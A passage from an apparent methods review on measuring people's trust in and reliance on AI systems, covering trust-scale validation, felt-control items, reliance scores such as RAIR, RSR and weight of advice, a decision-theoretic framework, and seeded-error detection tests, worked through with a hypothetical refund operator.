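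The 2025 experiment had 1,485 participants from the United States. Each watched two of four videos, one of a trustworthy system and one of an untrustworthy system, with a self-driving car in one and a chatbot in the other. The good car drove safely through a city, and the bad one appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one answered, for instance, that the sky is brown. Participants completed the scale after each video, with "the AI" in place of "the system", which gave 2,970 responses. The two models fitted as follows:

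| Index | Cut-off | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| CFI | at least .95 | .887 | .952 |
| SRMR | at most .08 | .085 | .051 |

The one-factor model did not fit acceptably on any index. The two-factor model fit much better, but its RMSEA was still far from the cut-off. Scharowski and colleagues recommend two separate scores and strongly advise against a single total.

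The comparison supports that advice, but the two-factor model can fit better than a bad model and still fit poorly. Near-synonyms such as "dependable" and "reliable" may share more than general trust, leaving correlations that two factors can't explain. RMSEA is also known to run high when items correlate very strongly, because small mismatches stand out when there is little error. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different trust scale, with a CFI of .955 and an RMSEA of .106. Under either explanation, researchers who want to interpret fine differences between scores should first find out which items cause the misfit.

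#### Is distrust a separate attitude?

The two factors might also be an artefact of wording. All the favourable statements fall into one factor and all the unfavourable ones into the other. People may answer unfavourable statements differently whatever the topic, or overlook that the direction has changed. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue against it using theory and the two scores' correlations with emotions. Trust correlated .41 with positive feelings and −.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated −.17 with positive feelings and .46 with negative ones. If distrust were trust reversed, its correlations should match those of trust apart from their signs.

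This evidence is weaker than it looks because some people tend to rate every statement highly. That would raise all four correlations, making the positive ones larger and the negative ones closer to zero, which is the pattern in the data. A better test would use trust items worded unfavourably ("The AI is unreliable") and distrust items worded favourably ("The AI would never deceive me"), to see whether items group into factors by their meaning or by the direction of their wording.

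McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, made a different recommendation from similar results. They gave 270 people written descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, and another 270 people descriptions of systems that acted with or without integrity. Trust scores differed strongly between the good and bad versions in every comparison. An exploratory analysis of the first group's answers found two factors, and a confirmatory analysis of the second group's answers supported them. McGrath and colleagues still defend using a single total score, because the high internal consistency of the whole scale (alpha = .94 in both groups) suggests that the items measure a similar construct.

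Alpha can't show whether the trust and distrust items should be combined into one total score. In Scharowski's data, alpha was .94 for the seven trust items and .88 for the five distrust items, and the two scores correlated −.70. If all items vary equally, these figures imply an alpha of about .94 for all twelve items, even though the one-factor model failed in the same data. McGrath and colleagues suggest that both factors may reflect a broader kind of trust. That could justify a total, but they would need to test a model that includes the broader factor and show that the total predicts something the separate scores don't.

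Some items have problems that no coefficient would reveal. In McGrath's first study, item 4 ("I am wary of the system") loaded on both factors. An overseer can reasonably be wary of a system and still trust it within limits, and an employer would want that. The item "I am familiar with the system" counts towards trust, but someone may be familiar with a system because they have spent years correcting its mistakes.

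#### What the correlations mean

To see whether the scale relates to other measures as it should, Scharowski and colleagues also asked about situational trust, or trust in the AI in the situation shown. They regarded it as related to general trust but distinct from it. The two measures correlated at .85, so they share 72% of their variance. They had predicted a strong correlation and took the result as support, noting that it was still less than perfect. But that standard rules out very little. If they had set an upper limit beforehand, such as .80, the same result would have counted against the claim that the scales measure different things.

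The figures are also inflated for some purposes, because the analysis pooled the answers to all four videos. A dangerous car lowers everyone's trust and raises everyone's distrust, which strengthens the correlation between the scores even if they are less closely related among people who watched the same video. Removing the differences between videos, using the published means and standard deviations, weakens the correlation between trust and distrust from −.70 to about −.46, and the correlation between trust and situational trust from .85 to about .73. If measurement error is the same for every video, the alphas drop to roughly .89 and .79. An employer comparing operators of one system should expect figures closer to these.

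The contrast between the videos explained 45% of the variance in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. So the scale responds to whether an AI behaves well, at least when the failures are glaring. The experiment doesn't show whether it would respond to an agent whose error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the sort of change an overseer is supposed to notice.

Participants also only watched a staged video, so they had nothing to lose and no decision to make. McGrath's participants, who read descriptions, were in the same position. But Scharowski and colleagues adopt a definition of trust as an attitude that matters under uncertainty and vulnerability, when a person's own goals depend on the system. Validation with spectators doesn't establish that the scale works for people who operate a system and bear the consequences, though it may well do so. It also doesn't show that people with high scores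 follow the AI more often, which needs records of behaviour.

#### A three-item version

Twelve items are too many to ask every half hour, so McGrath and colleagues selected three of them as a short form. The items cover how confident people feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and whether they can trust it. The short form's alpha was .97 in two further studies with about 180 people each. For three items, that implies an average correlation of about .92, so they are nearly redundant.

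The short form is fine for tracking whether trust is rising or falling. But McGrath and colleagues chose its items for their statistical performance and kept none of the long form's items on integrity. Short-form scores were still lower when the description showed an assistant acting without integrity, but a manager can't tell from the scores whether trust fell because the system made mistakes or because people suspect it of working against them.

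### How often researchers change the wording

A validation covers only the wording that its respondents saw. Of the 32 papers with multi-item trust questionnaires in Vereschak's review, 19 had changed the questionnaire. Eight had cut items and four had replaced words, for example "system" with "decision aid". Eight didn't report what they had changed. Vereschak and colleagues found no paper that had validated its changes. Practice in user-experience research is only somewhat better. The 2024 review found that 33 of 60 papers had adapted at least one scale, and 21 of those 33 reported no quality check.

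The name used for a technology can change how people answer a questionnaire about it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, asked 397 people to rate a technology under one of ten names, including "algorithm", "robot", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", using otherwise identical statements such as "[the term] is controllable by humans". The name affected how controllable people thought the technology was. In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker whose tasks or performance reviews came from a manager or from a system under one of six names. The system's name affected how people evaluated it, including how far they trusted it.

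These participants knew almost nothing about the technology except its name. People who use a particular agent every day know much more about it, so renaming it in a questionnaire may affect their answers less. Scores can also differ because different names make people think of, and therefore judge, different things. Under either explanation, researchers who compare a study of "algorithms" with a study of "AI" can't treat a difference in scores as a difference between the systems.

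Scharowski replaced "the system" with "the AI" and showed every participant the new wording. The validation results therefore apply to that version and don't show how the replacement changed the scores. Researchers who need to know can randomly assign half the respondents to the old wording and compare averages and factor loadings. Those with too few respondents for that should at least publish the exact items, which only 11 of the 33 papers with adapted scales in the 2024 review did in full.

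Researchers should be just as open about dropping items. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues removed one of their three controllability items because it lowered internal consistency. They disclosed the removal, printed the item, and reported that keeping it would not have changed their conclusion. These details fit in a footnote and let readers judge whether the remaining items still cover the construct.

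### Scales of felt control

Researchers often write their own items for felt control as well, and these can miss the construct or overlap with another scale. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a study of AI that suggests new directions to people browsing online content, measures perceived control with four items. One of them, "I could change direction at any time", fits the construct. But people could agree with another, "Content changes matched my expectations", without having any control, because a feed that ignored them and always showed the same kind of thing would match their expectations. The study also measures a sense of agency with three items. One of these, "I had influence over the recommendations", describes control at least as well as some of the control items do. Another, "I understood why the system recommended this content", concerns explanation. If scores on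 the two scales correlated, it would be hard to tell whether people feel control and agency together or the items overlap.

*Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control* (Chen, Slade and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on autonomous technologies has treated two feelings, loss of autonomy and loss of personal control, as one, and develops a scale for each using several methods and samples. Roughly, autonomy concerns whether a choice is one's own, while control concerns whether one can affect what happens. A passenger in a self-driving car may have freely chosen the trip and still feel unable to influence the driving.

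Chen and colleagues then surveyed separate samples about autonomous driving and autonomous shopping. Perceived loss of control influenced acceptance more in driving, where people mainly want to arrive, while perceived loss of autonomy mattered more in shopping, where choosing is part of the point. This is evidence that the scales measure different things, since two versions of one scale should show similar patterns in both settings. It isn't decisive, because when two predictors correlate strongly, small chance differences between samples can determine which one appears to matter.

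A more direct test is to measure how strongly the factors correlate. Researchers compute each factor's average variance extracted (AVE), the average share of variance in its items that the factor explains, and take the square root, which is roughly a typical loading. If the correlation between two factors exceeds these square roots, the factors are more closely related to each other than to their own items. *The persuasive power of large language models* applies this test to trust. In a three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, while the square roots of their AVEs were .814 and .899, so the researchers merged the two factors. Researchers who plan to report loss of autonomy and loss of control separately should run the same test on their own respondents and also compare a two-factor model with a one-factor model.

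Even well-separated scales of *loss* of control need care in a workplace, because "loss" implies that people had control before the technology took over. An operator who learned the job with the AI already in place has nothing to compare it with and may report no loss, despite having less control than a colleague who misses the old system.

### When the feeling is what matters

These demands are too strict for questions about experience, where a feeling of control is important in itself. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) compared three ways of replying to email: without AI, by prompting an AI, and with a design in which the AI asked questions about the incoming message and drafted a reply from the answers. Participants felt less agency and less control with the question-based design than with the other two. The published statistics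 imply that there were only twelve participants, but the differences were large and consistent. A designer who wants people to feel that their emails are their own should take this result seriously, even if users could edit every word before sending. Participants are the best authority on how much control they felt, so a questionnaire is a better measure of it than a log of edits.

Felt control may also affect oversight, because operators who believe their interventions achieve nothing may stop intervening. Low felt-control scores are therefore a good reason to investigate. Sometimes the operators will be right, for example because refunds they reject are issued anyway.

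High scores don't guarantee that people have control, because people can only report the control they believe they have. A radiologist who hasn't noticed that her override button is broken may still give a high rating. A company could find out how closely its ratings track real control by running an exercise with simulated refunds. Half the operators, chosen at random, would get a working stop button, and the other half would get an identical-looking one that acts too late to stop the refund. If both groups report the same control, the questionnaire doesn't detect the difference. If their ratings differ, operators can notice this particular failure under these conditions, but the company still has to test the button itself.

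## Reliance scores computed from decisions

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can score it from the decisions people make when an AI advises them, without asking how they feel. Most of these scores come from a two-step task called the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who get advice from one or more AIs, has a typical design. In each trial, participants read a person's profile, made a binary prediction about that person and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to select the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made their prediction again and gave a new confidence rating.

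Suppose the refund company gives Carla, one of its operators, 100 receipts to judge as genuine or forged. Alone, she is right 70% of the time. The AI is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers. On average, both are right on 63 receipts (0.7 × 0.9 × 100), only the AI is right on 27, only Carla is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3. They therefore agree on 66 receipts and disagree on 34. Suppose also that Carla never changes her answer when the AI agrees with her. When it disagrees, she switches to its answer on 18 of the 27 receipts where it is right and on 3 of the 7 where it is wrong, keeping her own correct answer on the other 4. She ends up with 63 + 18 + 4 = 85 correct answers.

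### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The two simplest scores don't require anyone to know the correct answers:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

Carla's agreement fraction is 87/100 = 87%, and her switch fraction is 21/34 = 62%. The agreement fraction is high mainly because she and the AI often reach the same answer independently. It would still have been 66% if she had ignored the AI completely. The switch fraction doesn't have this problem, but it counts a change for the worse the same as a change for the better.

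*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the agreement fraction reveals little about decision accuracy. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow two-thirds of its advice, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%. In a set of three cases, for example, someone who rejects only the wrong recommendation gets all three right, while someone who accepts it and rejects one of the correct ones gets only one right. Schöffer et al. (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also stress the need to distinguish reliance from decision quality.

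For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice is 0 if the person keeps their first answer and 1 if they adopt the advice. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 500 chickpeas, sees the advice "700" and settles on 650 has a weight of advice of 0.75. If the jar holds 403, relying on the advice made the answer worse, which the score doesn't show.

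Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people tasks of this kind, as well as multiple-choice logic questions, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. To count how often people relied on the advice about jars, the researchers had to choose how far an answer must move towards the advice to count as reliance. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of trials if the answer had to move more than 1% of the way, 60.7% if it had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if it had to move more than 99% of the way. Bo and colleagues published results for all three thresholds, and other researchers should do the same.

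The weight of advice is also unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. One participant guessed 600, saw the advice "544" and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of 3,880 / −56 = −69.3. A few such values can dominate an average, so Bo and colleagues excluded values above 5 or below −5.

### Three views of the same decision

To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers also need the correct answers, which they use in three main ways. The *traditional view* compares the final answer with the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *appropriateness view*, which also uses the person's first answer and covers only cases where just one of the two, the person or the AI, was right at first. Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed the *dominance view* in 2023. It assesses whether the technology's influence on the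 person was beneficial or detrimental.

The table below shows how each view classifies the eight possible combinations set out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024). The fourth column adds Carla's receipts.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Carla's receipts | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
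| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
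| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 63 | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

Under the traditional view, the three receipts that Carla and the AI both misjudged count as over-reliance, because she ended up with the AI's wrong answer. The appropriateness view leaves them out because she might have made the same mistakes without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. The labels can also be confusing, since the dominance view classifies Carla's correct switch to good advice as "beneficial over-reliance".

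Casolin and colleagues' main objection to the traditional view is that it can't separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. This is a good reason to prefer the appropriateness view when studying how advice influences people. But an error that Carla and the AI both make harms the company as much as one she accepts against her own first judgement, so a measure of oversight quality has to count shared errors.

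The appropriateness view has two scores, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to correct advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR = correct first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Carla's RAIR is 18/27 = 67% and her RSR is 4/7 = 57%. Neither score means much alone. Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores it all has the reverse. Someone who accepts 60% of the advice at random has, on average, a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 40%. So if the two add up to about 100%, the person can't tell good advice from bad. Carla's add up to 124%, which suggests she can to some extent.

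Bo and colleagues combine the scores into a ratio, RAIR / (1 − RSR), which is 1 for people who accept advice at random. Carla's ratio is 1.56. It would have been 4.67 if she had resisted two more of the AI's wrong recommendations, and undefined if she had resisted all seven, because the denominator would be zero. Publishing RAIR and RSR separately is therefore safer.

The dominance view uses odds ratios. Its automation-bias ratio is

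[DO / (N − DO)] / [BS / (N − BS)]

where N is the number of cases, DO counts correct first answers changed to wrong advice (detrimental over-reliance) and BS counts correct first answers kept against wrong advice (beneficial self-reliance). A ratio above 1 indicates that the AI dominates people in a harmful way. Carla's is (3/97) / (4/96) = 0.74. If she had accepted one more wrong recommendation, it would have been (4/96) / (3/97) = 1.35, so a single receipt can reverse the verdict. A matching ratio for "detrimental algorithmic aversion" compares wrong first answers kept against correct advice with wrong first answers changed to correct advice. For Carla it is (9/91) / (18/82) = 0.45, and a value below 1 means that the AI's influence helped.

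### How researchers use the three views

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 peer-reviewed experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance (RAIR), nine relative self-reliance (RSR) and eight under-reliance. Twenty studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it probably makes the field's measurement of reliance look more careful than it is.

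Studies that report a score with the same name may have computed it differently. Carla's over-reliance is 60% in the traditional view (6 of the 10 receipts that the AI misjudged) and 43% in the appropriateness view (3 of 7). The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same three receipts by all 34 disagreements, giving 9%. For RSR, Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the person's first answer was right. For their multiple-choice questions, Bo and colleagues also count cases where the person and the AI began with different wrong answers. Such cases were probably common, because people's first answers were right only 36% of the time.

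The traditional view also misclassifies some cases in multiple-choice tasks. A person who chooses option B, sees the AI recommend C and stays with B has rejected the advice. If both options are wrong, the traditional view still counts the case as over-reliance (first row of the table).

Researchers should also check formulas before copying them. In the appendix to the review, the RSR formula has the same numerator and denominator, so everyone would score 100%, and the formula for weight of advice has its numerator and denominator swapped. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines both relative scores correctly in words but labels the RSR formula as RAIR. Working through a small example by hand would catch such mistakes.

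Raees and Papangelis call for standard metrics, partly because findings on how to improve reliance are mixed. In their summary, making people think before they accept advice helped, while explanations based on examples had no effect. Some of the differences between studies may come from their use of different scores. Until researchers agree on a standard, they could publish how many decisions fell into each of the eight combinations. For yes-or-no tasks, readers could then compute whichever score they prefer.

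### How few decisions the scores depend on

Carla judged 100 receipts, but her RAIR is computed from only 27 of them and her RSR from 7. One different decision would change RAIR by about 4 percentage points and RSR by about 14. If the AI were right 98% of the time, on average only 1.4 receipts in 100 would have both a correct first answer and wrong advice. Carla's RSR would depend on about one decision and would often be 0%, 100% or impossible to compute. To collect 30 such receipts, the company would need about 430 receipts in total with the weaker AI and over 2,100 with the better one.

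It is also optimistic to assume that Carla's errors are independent of the AI's. A blurred receipt is hard for both of them, so she is probably right less often than usual when the AI is wrong. If she is right on only 40% of the AI's errors, her RSR is computed from four receipts instead of seven.

Actual experiments can have even fewer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions in batches of six, and the AI's advice was wrong on two questions in each batch. A participant's RSR for a batch could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, or undefined if their first answers to both of those questions were wrong. Averaging over many people can still reveal differences between groups, but individual scores are too coarse to judge anyone by.

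Undefined scores can also bias the group average. Someone who gets 40% of the questions right without the AI has a 36% chance of being wrong on both of the AI's errors (0.6 × 0.6). For someone who gets 70% right, the chance is 9%. An average of individual RSRs therefore leaves out weaker participants more often. Researchers can instead pool all the decisions in a group before dividing, as Bo and colleagues did. People with better first answers then influence the result more, because they contribute more cases to RSR.

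RAIR has a related problem when an employer uses it to compare people. If an expert's first answers are wrong on only five very difficult receipts, the expert's RAIR is based on those five. A novice's RAIR might be based on forty receipts, most of them easy ones where good advice is much easier to recognise. The novice could score higher without being any better at judging advice.

### When appropriate reliance is just accuracy

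In a yes-or-no task with fixed advice, there are only two ways to be right. People can follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, and rejecting a wrong "yes" automatically gives the correct "no". The share of decisions that count as appropriate reliance in the traditional view is therefore equal to accuracy:

accuracy = a × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

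where a is the AI's accuracy. This is why Carla's 85 correct answers are also 85 cases of appropriate reliance in the table.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, point out this equivalence and show why it matters. In their study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. In the simplest version, participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation. In the fullest version, they also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with an explanation.

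| | Simplest version | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance (= accuracy) | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |

Participants who saw the richer display followed correct advice 9.6 percentage points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often. They mostly agreed with the AI more, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Reporting the first row as evidence that a richer display helps people rely on AI appropriately would therefore be misleading. On a set of difficult listings where the AI was right only 25% of the time, the same behaviour would have given 49.8% accuracy with the simplest version and 45.9% with the fullest. Across all four versions, the differences in how people handled wrong advice could have been due to chance, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that any version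 helped people tell good advice from bad.

Participants who accepted every recommendation without looking at the car would have been right 75% of the time and had a better "appropriate reliance" score than any group in the study. A company that rewards people for this score therefore rewards them for approving everything, at least when the AI is better than they are. Reporting separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice would reveal when a good score comes from approving everything.

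### Separating how often people rely on AI from when they do

RAIR and RSR treat good and bad advice separately, but they still score each decision by its outcome. The person deciding doesn't know whether the advice is correct, only how likely it is to be. Suppose Carla knows that she is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, and that nothing about a receipt tells her anything more. Out of 100 receipts, they would disagree on about 34, and the AI would be right on 27 of those, or 79%. Her best policy is therefore to accept its advice every time. If she does, her RSR is 0% and she counts as over-relying on the other seven receipts, even though she made the best possible use of what she knew.

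Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance (accept correct advice and reject wrong advice) lacks a proper statistical basis. They also show that it leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the AI's advice more. Yet under this definition, researchers often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. The definition also treats a wrong choice between two almost equally likely answers as just as bad as an obvious mistake.

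Their alternative starts from the *reliance level*, the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. In a yes-or-no task, this equals the switch fraction. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

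For example, suppose 22 of the 34 receipts on which Carla and the AI disagree are printed, and the AI is right about all of them. The other 12 are handwritten, and the AI is right about 5 of these and Carla about 7. The framework uses four quantities:

- The *baseline* is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Here that means always following it, which gives 90 correct answers.
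- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's result. Following the AI on printed receipts and Carla on handwritten ones gives 63 + 22 + 7 = 92.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best result possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as Carla does, which is 21 times. Following it on 21 printed receipts and Carla on the other 13 receipts gives 63 + 21 + 7 = 91.
- *Behavioural performance* is what Carla actually achieves, 85.

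Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, the most that combining person and AI could add:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline) = (92 − 91) / 2 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behavioural performance) / (benchmark − baseline) = (91 − 85) / 2 = 3

Carla gets seven fewer receipts right than the ideal decision-maker. She loses one because of how often she follows the AI, and six because she misjudges which receipts to follow it on. A manager who saw only that she had rejected nine correct recommendations and accepted three wrong ones would probably tell her to follow the AI more. The framework suggests it would be better to tell her that the AI is weak on handwriting.

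Even when the reliance loss is small, following the AI more often could still help. If Carla accepted all its advice, she would get 90 receipts right instead of 85. The ideal reliance level is right for someone who knows exactly when to follow the AI. Until Carla learns that, she would do better to follow it more often than the ideal level.

The framework also lets some mistakes count more than others, whereas RAIR and RSR treat them alike. If accepting a forged receipt costs the company fifty times as much as rejecting a genuine one, the payoff can include those costs.

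#### Re-analysing an experiment on explanations

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues published an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw explanations of the advice. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve results further. Explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the researchers suspected that they made people over-rely on the AI.

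Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and also found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this reduced performance very little, and most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The researchers suggest designing explanations that help people recognise where the AI tends to fail, instead of trying to raise or lower their general trust in it.

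The measured size of each loss depends on how researchers estimate the benchmark. When every case is different, they can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues treat each observed outcome as if the ideal decision-maker could have known it in advance. On Carla's receipts, that decision-maker would get all 34 disagreements right, and the benchmark would be 97. Her reliance loss would grow from one receipt to six while her discrimination loss stayed at six, so the advice to her manager would be quite different.

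Guo and colleagues say this method gives an upper bound. As a check, they also estimated the benchmark from groups of similar cases, which gives a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions. Other researchers who use the framework should report both estimates. The framework requires a first answer and a choice between two recommendations, so it doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where people often settle between the two.

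### Does asking for a first answer change behaviour?

Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice. Researchers can't compute RAIR or RSR without that answer, but someone who has already thought about a question may treat the advice differently from someone who sees the question and advice together. In an earlier experiment mentioned by He and colleagues, Zana Buçinca and colleagues used a first answer as one of three ways to make people think before accepting advice, and found that these reduced over-reliance. Studies that ask for a first answer to measure reliance are therefore using a procedure that has also been tested as a way to reduce over-reliance.

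Bo and colleagues defend the two-step task by arguing that crowd workers have little reason to engage with a question, so if they see the advice immediately, they may rely on it far more than real users would. This is a good argument when real users try a problem first, like a student who checks her own solution with a chatbot. It doesn't apply to an operator who always sees a receipt and the AI's verdict together. For that operator, a two-step test would probably make reliance look more appropriate than it is.

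In 2021, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to assess whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with the question, and others gave their own assessment before seeing it. The two groups' accuracy didn't clearly differ. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed these data and found that people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore bring people closer to the ideal reliance level without helping them recognise bad advice. This evidence is only suggestive, because the framework uses the baseline to scale both losses, and the baselines differed slightly between the groups.

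Other features of these experiments could have similar effects. He and colleagues disabled the submit button for 30 seconds on each question, and Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds. These delays discourage careless clicking, but they may also make people seem more careful than they would be with ordinary software.

A company can check whether its test has this problem by randomly assigning half its operators to the two-step task and showing the other half the advice immediately. It can then compare how often the two groups accept wrong advice in their final answers. If the rates are similar, it can use RAIR and RSR with more confidence.

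Another option is to give the receipts to a separate group of operators who never see the advice. Suppose they make the same mistake as the AI on 30% of the receipts it misjudges, while operators who see the advice do so on 60%. The advice then accounts for about 30 of those 60 percentage points, although the comparison doesn't show which operators it influenced. Mishra and colleagues didn't ask for first answers, so their study shows how often people agreed with the AI but not how often it changed their minds. An unaided group would have helped them estimate the AI's influence.

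### Long texts and agents

All of these scores assume that the AI gives one recommendation and that the person makes one decision about it. All except agreement, switching and weight of advice also assume that the correct answer is known. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains why these assumptions often fail for language models. A long answer can be partly right. In a conversation, early suggestions can influence how people frame a problem before they decide anything. Personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, so nobody can say which advice people should have followed.

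A reliance score can treat a whole conversation as the advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recorded whether people approved of an expert opinion before and after they talked with an AI. In each version of the conversation, between 38% and 44% of all participants changed from approval to rejection, and the study counted moving away from the experts as reliance on the AI. This works as a switch score, but it can't show which part of the conversation changed people's minds. A comparison group that reconsidered the question for the same length of time without an AI would show how many people change their minds anyway.

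*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a dashboard with a language-model interface and asked participants how willing they would be to rely on each for later tasks. Asking makes sense when one of the systems doesn't give AI recommendations that people could accept or reject. But the answers measure intentions, and researchers would still have to show that those intentions predict behaviour.

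For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing the AI's text with the person's final version, for instance by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other). A low edit distance means the person kept most of the text, but they may have checked every word first. Edit distance is also a poor measure of a change's importance. If an operator corrects a refund from £900 to £90 in a 300-word letter, the edit distance is one character.

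Scoring each claim in a text separately seems more promising, and acceptance of individual components is one of the measures Ibrahim and colleagues propose. Suppose an AI's summary of a customer's complaint contains 12 claims, of which 2 are false. An expert could mark the false claims, and the company could count how many of them the operator removed and how many true claims the operator kept. These counts closely resemble the traditional scores but don't require a first answer from the operator. However, the expert has to decide how to divide the text into claims. Two experts should therefore divide it independently, to check whether the result depends on who does it.

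Where there is no correct text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. This brings back the problem that Guo and colleagues identified. Someone who follows sensible career advice and loses the new job in a recession would count as over-reliant, even though they didn't rely on the AI too much. Outcomes are still useful for comparing large groups, because luck then tends to average out.

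These scores are even harder to compute for agents, because people delegate work to avoid doing it themselves, and asking them for a first answer every time would defeat that purpose. The refund company could ask for one on a random 5% of refunds, before the operator sees what the agent proposes. If operators decide correctly 70% of the time and the agent 98%, the company would need to sample over 2,100 refunds, from a total of about 43,000, to base RSR on 30 decisions.

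The decisions in a longer job also depend on one another. If an operator lets an agent match a complaint to the wrong customer in its second step, the next ten steps may all look correct given that mistake. Scoring each of those ten steps would exaggerate the operator's failure if they counted as over-reliance, or hide it if they counted as appropriate reliance. It would be better to score the job once, at the first step where the operator could have noticed the mistake, and to record separately how much harm followed.

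## Detection tests with known errors

Reliance scores need cases where the AI is wrong, and a good AI supplies few of them. In a detection test, the refund company supplies the errors itself. It takes some of the agent's correct decisions, changes a recipient or an amount, mixes the altered decisions with unaltered ones and records what operators do with each. There are four possible results:

| | Operator rejects | Operator accepts |
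|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | Hit | Miss |
| Correct output | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate H is the share of seeded errors that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects. Someone has to check the unaltered outputs for errors first, because otherwise rejecting one of the agent's own errors would count as a false alarm.

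Many tests record only hits. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71 of them, but did not measure false alarms. A system that flagged every sentence might have caught all 100. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both hits and false alarms. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, against customer reviews. The models' combined hit rate was 99.3% when they saw only the recommendation and 100% when it came with the most detailed account of how an assistant had checked it. But one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed, a problem that hit rates alone would not have revealed.

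### Sensitivity and criterion

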